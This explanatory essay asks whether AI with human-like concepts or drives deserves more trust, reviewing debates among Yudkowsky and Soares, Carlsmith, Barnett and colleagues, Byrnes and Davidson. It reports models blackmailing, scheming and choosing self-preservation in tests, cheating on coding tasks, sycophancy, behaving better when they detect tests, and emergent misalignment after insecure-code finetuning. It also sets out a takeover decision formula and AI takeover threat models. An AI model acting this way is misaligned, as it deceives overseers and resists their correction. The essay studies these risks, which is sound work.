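But the parallels are easier to find because the comparison is so general. Tremblay and colleagues describe both kinds of mind as systems that take in, encode and retrieve information, which is also true of a library. Two systems can both rely on statistics but use different ones, as the panda photograph shows. Tremblay and colleagues also set out to support the case that humans and AI are alike, and they chose how to weigh the articles, so the number of articles is little indication of how strong the case is.

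Training can also change how closely a network resembles people. Binz and colleagues made Llama more humanlike by training it on people's choices, while Ozeki and colleagues' comparison suggests that training a network to reason can make it less humanlike. The man might therefore be wrong about one chatbot and right about another, even if both began as the same network.

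## Would an AI with a more human-like mind deserve more trust?

An AI that used human concepts would be easier to predict than one that didn't, so it would deserve somewhat more trust. Giving it human drives too would be riskier, because people often abuse power and an advanced AI could have more power than any person ever has. An AI with motives quite unlike ours might also be safe, as long as it reliably refused to do serious harm, but that would be harder for us to check.

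### The argument from alien drives

Since training affects how closely a model resembles people, developers could try to make future systems more human-like. This would matter most if Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are right about the alternative. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that AI with inhuman motives will destroy nearly everything people care about. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

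1. An AI built with anything like current methods will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that such an AI would like best is one that humans would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligent AI with these methods, it will take over and leave almost nothing that humans value.

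The first premise relies on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but it didn't make people want descendants above all else. It gave them appetites for things like sex and sugar, which tended to lead to descendants in the conditions of the time. Once people had better technology, they could satisfy the same appetites by using condoms during sex and eating ice cream, which don't tend to lead to descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI training. Developers may reward helpful answers but end up with an AI whose drives produce such answers only in conditions like those of training.

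Whether the second premise holds depends on how hard the AI pursues its goals. Sweetness was a good sign of nourishment in the foods our ancestors could gather. But someone who could make any food, and wanted only the sweetest, would end up eating only syrup and become malnourished. Similarly, an AI's goals might lead it to rank ordinary options as we do but to disagree badly with us about which of all possible options is best.

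Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would have a reason to take over because a system with many preferences probably has at least one it can never fully satisfy, so it would always have some use for more matter and energy.

### Could an AI with strange motives be safe?

Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, doubts the first premise. Before a language model learns to be an assistant, it has learned from human text what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so developers can train it to act on concepts it already has. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors aim directly at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A model that understands honesty is easier to train to be honest, though understanding it doesn't guarantee that the model will be.

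Carlsmith uses "human-like" to mean only that an AI's motives use human concepts. An AI that wanted nothing but paperclips would qualify if it meant the same by "paperclip" as we do. So he discusses similar concepts but leaves out similar drives, though both are part of shared cognitive structure.

He also thinks pessimists count the evidence unfairly, because they treat incidents such as the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as a sign that AI is hard to control but don't treat good behaviour as a sign that it is easy. Suppose we think AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and the chance of an alarming incident this year is 60% if it is hard and 30% if it is easy. An incident should raise our confidence that AI is hard to control from 50% to 67%, and a year without one should lower it from 50% to 36%.

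Carlsmith still finds it plausible that current methods produce strange motives. In a talk in December 2025, he quoted a model's chain of thought about whether to cheat on a task, which kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions". He isn't sure what to make of this, but it didn't make him want to trust the model.

His main reply is that strange motives need not lead to disaster. He agrees that we couldn't safely let an AI with strange motives run the world, but he doesn't think developers should build an AI for that purpose. He thinks they should build one that follows instructions and refuses to "go rogue", for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. The AI would refuse such actions whatever the results, just as a person who is honest in this way won't lie today even if her honesty will lead her to tell five lies next week.

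Such an AI has to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Carlsmith thinks it can do this well enough with slightly odd concepts, just as image-recognition systems can sort ordinary photographs even though adversarial examples fool them. He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The AI might still be honest whenever it matters. People's ideas of honesty also differ slightly, and we don't conclude from this that some of them are dishonest.

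In the earlier example, a clinic starts earning a fee for every scan. The patient would be equally well informed whether his doctor told him about the fee because she would feel ashamed not to, or a chatbot told him because it had some peculiar aversion to leaving out facts about money.

An AI with strange motives will behave oddly in some situations, but this would cause a catastrophe only if it sought power in a situation where it could do enormous harm. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't do enough to show that this would happen.

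He also points out that an AI could have some desire for power without acting on it. We can express this as a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover would succeed, *G* what the AI would gain from success, *L* what it would lose by failing, and *C* its aversion to the act itself. It will try only if:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*

If *G* is 10, *L* is 20 and *C* is 5, an AI with a 50% chance of success won't try, because the left side is −5. With a 90% chance, the left side is 7, so it will. As an AI becomes more powerful, fear of failure restrains it less, until only its aversion to the act holds it back. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by taking over. Carlsmith is hopeful mainly about AI of intermediate ability, which developers could keep from getting easy opportunities to take over.

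### Why strange motives are harder to trust

Carlsmith accepts that an AI's refusals may be hard to make reliable. An AI pursuing a goal may look for ways around whatever its developers have forbidden. An AI that won't lie, for example, may mislead people with carefully chosen truths. A big enough prize will outweigh an aversion to lying that is too weak, but an absolute aversion may make the AI so preoccupied with avoiding any risk of a lie that it is useless. These problems would arise even if the AI used exactly our concepts.

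One commenter on the essay doubts that current training can instil such refusals deeply. People often follow rules because they want to think of themselves as decent, but an AI trained mainly to get results might learn a strong drive to succeed that its prohibitions only weakly restrain.

Carlsmith also concedes that unfamiliar motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict. If we knew a system recognised cats exactly as people do, we would be more confident about how it would label a new picture. Benson-Tilsen makes much the same point about minds in general. But Carlsmith says similarity to humans is only one possible source of confidence, and that developers can also train a system on some situations and test it on others.

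This works for recognising cats because an image-recognition system isn't trying to pass a test. An AI might behave well to mislead its testers. Carlsmith calls this scheming and worries about it a great deal. Even without a plan to deceive anyone, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario. So test results, which would have to replace likeness to humans as a reason for trust, are weakest as evidence about the situations that matter most.

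Some of an AI's concepts may also need to match human ones more closely than others. In his next essay, Carlsmith gives manipulation as an example. Killing everyone is easy to recognise as forbidden, but it is much harder to say when an adviser who understands people extremely well has moved from informing them to manipulating them. An AI with a slightly different concept of manipulation could steer people in ways they would reject if they understood them. Carlsmith thinks human-like concepts matter more here. For example, a chatbot trying to persuade the thyroid patient to take his pills could explain the risks of stopping, or it could choose whichever facts would frighten him most.

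Carlsmith's reply refutes the claim that an AI with strange motives must cause a disaster. But he doesn't show how to recognise which AIs with such motives would not cause one, and he calls relying on a superintelligence with strange motives extremely dangerous.

### Is AI misconduct human or alien?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the first premise more firmly. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares's online appendix offers six kinds of evidence for alien drives:

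- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in an invented scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- An update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide.

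Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, and that Hitler was a real person. They conclude that the evidence fits "human drives" better than alien ones. Carlsmith, who takes the danger more seriously, has similarly noticed that when models have sought power in tests, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or surviving. He knows of no model that has reasoned that it is an alien and should therefore take over, though he warns that this could change fast.

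Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they think it is more like how a person learns. A child who grows up among people who all think charging interest is immoral will probably come to think so too.

But misconduct that looks human is weak evidence of human drives, because we would expect a system trained on human text to misbehave in human-sounding ways whatever the cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers sounded human but was false. Similarly, a model could write a blackmail letter that reads like a desperate person's without having anything like desperation.

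The same problem affects another argument by Barnett and colleagues. Yudkowsky and Soares say we can learn little about a chatbot's goals from its friendliness, since developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, because she might be planning to poison everyone. But we dismiss that idea partly because we know why people bring cookies to work, since we have done it ourselves or can easily imagine doing it. The dispute is about whether we can understand a chatbot in this way.

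Both sides have an interest in the answer. Barnett and his co-authors run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. One commenter on their essay complained about this, and another replied that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute depends on donors who fear AI.

### When bad code leads to other bad behaviour

A 2025 experiment is a better test of the two theories. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues further trained a normally well-behaved chatbot on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. All the examples were about programming. Afterwards, in a minority of its answers to unrelated questions, the chatbot gave malicious advice or said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original chatbot hardly ever did this.

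The researchers also trained a version on similar code in which the user had asked for the security holes for a harmless reason, such as teaching a class. This version did not become malicious in the same general way. The change therefore came from what the code suggested about the assistant who wrote it, since the code alone can't explain it.

This supports explaining the result in human terms. As Carlsmith describes it, the model seems to work out what kind of person would write such code and then play that person. Someone who secretly leaves a customer's website open to thieves may well be malicious in other ways, but a teacher who prepares a flawed example isn't being malicious.

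The villain that the model plays comes from human culture, but people don't become villains this way. If a company made a programmer write insecure code for a month, he might become careless or cynical, but he would be unlikely to start praising the enslavement of humanity. Carlsmith himself says the result is weird and in some ways not especially human.

The experiment therefore counts against both simple theories. Barnett and colleagues are right that the misconduct has human content. But the patient needs to know how a chatbot's behaviour in one situation carries over to another, and in this experiment it did so in a way that few people would have predicted from what they know about humans.

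### Giving an AI a human-like character

Anthropic tries to make use of this tendency. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic generally prefers teaching good judgement to imposing strict rules, because training even a narrow habit can change a model's idea of what it is. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this wouldn't help. Claude might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to.

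In a preface that isn't part of the official text of its constitution, Anthropic explains why it uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude. It thinks Claude will probably reason with human concepts because it learned from human text, and that encouraging certain human-like qualities "may be actively desirable".

Under the constitution, though, Claude should not undermine human oversight of AI, even when oversight seems to conflict with ethics and Claude is confident that it is right. Most people would refuse such a requirement. Anthropic's reason for it is that training is imperfect, so a version of Claude could have bad values or mistaken beliefs, and people need to be able to correct it. Claude should not work against authorised people who want to stop or change it, but it doesn't have to obey them blindly. As Carlsmith observes, humans don't like others to shut them down or brainwash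 them, so an AI that closely resembled us in this respect would be harder to correct.

So even a company that wants its AI to have human-like virtues makes an exception where being human-like could be dangerous. The constitution is a statement of aims, and Anthropic admits that Claude may not always meet them. It also isn't independent support for Carlsmith's views, since he is one of its lead authors.

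### Building in human social drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) considers copying some human drives in AI, as well as human concepts. He imagines a future AI that learns much as the human brain does. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, which determines what the system finds rewarding, as hunger makes eating rewarding for us. Byrnes expects that without social drives, such an AI would lie and cheat whenever doing so benefited it.

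He would start with two drives. The first, Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to think that someone you care about is happy and unpleasant to think they are suffering. The second, Approval Reward, makes it pleasant when that person thinks well of you. He suggests that in humans this drive develops into pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

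Neither sympathy nor a desire for approval would be safe on its own. An AI with only sympathy might try to maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. One that wanted only approval might brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes hopes that a desire to respect people's wishes and follow social norms would restrain the first impulse, and that sincere pride in honesty would restrain the second. There should be a range in which sympathy is strong enough to have an effect without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know where it is.

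Byrnes also distinguishes being honest from seeming honest. An AI that seeks a particular person's approval will probably learn first how to seem honest to that person. The sycophancy of some chatbots suggests this danger is real. Byrnes would rather start from a dislike of being confused, which he thinks grew, in him, into pride in clarity and honesty. He admits that he may prefer to build an AI like himself partly because familiarity is comforting.

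Byrnes thinks using humans as a model for AI is useful partly because people can draw on their experience of one another to predict what might go wrong, as the patient does when he asks whether his doctor earns a fee. But human drives might have different effects in an AI without a human body or childhood. Humans also have some built-in ways of recognising creatures to care about, and an AI might care about different things. It could be as indifferent to people as we are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

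Nobody has built the system Byrnes describes, and he thinks the world he imagines would probably end in human extinction. His proposal also does not explain how today's language models work.

### Would human motives survive great power?

Human kindness and honesty have developed among people who need one another and can punish one another. Byrnes considers whether they would last without those conditions. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. If all honesty worked like this, an AI clever enough never to get caught would have no reason to be honest. But he would also feel ashamed of a lie that the other person didn't mind, and he readily disagrees with people who will think less of him for it. He concludes that some virtues could survive an extreme difference in power, but only if the AI's motives develop in the right way.

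History gives us little reason to assume that human motives would pass this test. In his talk, Carlsmith says he thinks we wouldn't want any human to be an all-powerful dictator. A copy of a kind doctor's mind might be as trustworthy in a surgery as she is and still be a bad choice to govern a country. She has never been free to do what she likes with nobody to stop her, so neither she nor her patients know how she would behave.

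To reduce the risk, Carlsmith recommends that developers raise an AI's ability only where it has no opportunity to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at the new level, and then give it more responsibility. He compares this to getting to know a brain emulation before trusting it with an important job, rather than giving it an intelligence-enhancing drug on its first day at work.

Barnett and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect AI to pass through many stages between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, has considerable power but couldn't conquer the world. Gradual progress would give developers time to notice and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if captive dragons will roast you once they are fully grown, it doesn't matter how quickly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues object that the dragons are imaginary, but gradual progress still helps only if an AI's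 behaviour at one stage is a good guide to its behaviour at the next.

### Which takeover would be worse?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares an AI seizing control of the world with a person or small group doing so with the help of AI. He leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse, though he calls the piece a rough research note.

He starts from the claim that current AI systems are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still sometimes does. Developers reward AI for being nice, and they can monitor it far more closely than parents or police can monitor a person.

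But neither an average AI nor an average person would take over the world, so we have to compare those that would. Davidson thinks AIs may have better values than people on average, but that their values could also vary more, because we know so little about future systems. Suppose we score how good a person's or an AI's values are, with 0 for the average person, and that any person or AI scoring below −2 would seize power if they could. The numbers below are invented, and we assume that scores follow a bell curve.

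| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 3 |
| Share scoring below −2 | 2% | 16% |
| Average score of those below −2 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

In this example, AI is better on average, but an AI that seizes power is worse than a person who does.

Davidson gives a reason to doubt this picture. Whether someone seizes power may depend less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. If goals and this respect were unrelated, an AI that seized power would have the same goals, on average, as any other AI, and in the example its takeover would be better than a human's. He also suspects that the people most likely to seize power are self-obsessed and ruthless, and that humans are more likely than AI to be sadistic or vengeful.

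Davidson's starting point is questionable, because developers can only reward an AI for appearing nice. He acknowledges that AI may learn to trick its trainers more often as it becomes more capable. Future systems may also spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward productivity. They could learn to avoid doing anything a task doesn't require, which would be a bad attitude in an AI that ruled the world. Carlsmith's concern about how AI generalises also applies here.

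Davidson doesn't suggest letting AI take over, and he considers both outcomes terrible. But his comparison helps separate sharing our concepts from sharing our drives. He expects AI to share our concepts because he thinks the world divides naturally into categories that both people and AI will learn. This makes him less worried that AI will want something bizarre. Human drives such as sadism and vengefulness make him more afraid of a human ruler. If he is right, the safest AI would understand cruelty as we do but not be tempted by it.

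### Is distrust of AI a prejudice?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is hostility towards outsiders. He writes that "hate" and "intolerance" aren't too strong as words for it, in a passage Carlsmith quotes in an earlier essay. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, people fear future AI more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to kill people or overthrow governments, and more likely to want a worthless future. Hanson denies both claims. He expects AI to think and act roughly as humans do, because people will design it to fill human roles, and he expects laws and social pressure to restrain it as they restrain us. He also thinks human values will change so much that our descendants may seem as alien as any machine. If Hanson is right, the extra fear of AI is just a preference for our own group.

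Carlsmith answers that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes murdering people and you don't, it isn't bigotry to keep Bob away from your children. Yudkowsky and others who share his fears don't object to AI because it is made of silicon, and they are generally willing to care about the welfare of AI that can feel. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AI will fit into the economy to the claim that it will share our values. An employee can do a job well for years while wanting something quite different from what his employer wants. Laws also protect people only as long as someone can enforce them, and that may no longer be possible if AI has most of the power.

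Carlsmith finds Hanson's point about our descendants harder to dismiss. If their values would horrify us even after careful reflection, that is a reason to worry about them too, but it doesn't make AI any safer. Still, most of us would feel uneasy about controlling what future people value, and he thinks we should feel some of that unease about controlling what AI values.

A commenter on the essay says Hanson also objects to treating all AI systems as a single group. Clever people could unite against everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. AI systems may likewise have conflicting interests, and some might side with humans against other AI systems.

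Hanson's charge is fair against someone who distrusts a chatbot only because it isn't human. The patient can test himself by imagining a human doctor who is just as hard to predict and has just as short a record. His distrust of the chatbot isn't prejudice if he would be equally wary of her, but if he would trust her anyway, he is doing so because she is human rather than because of her record.
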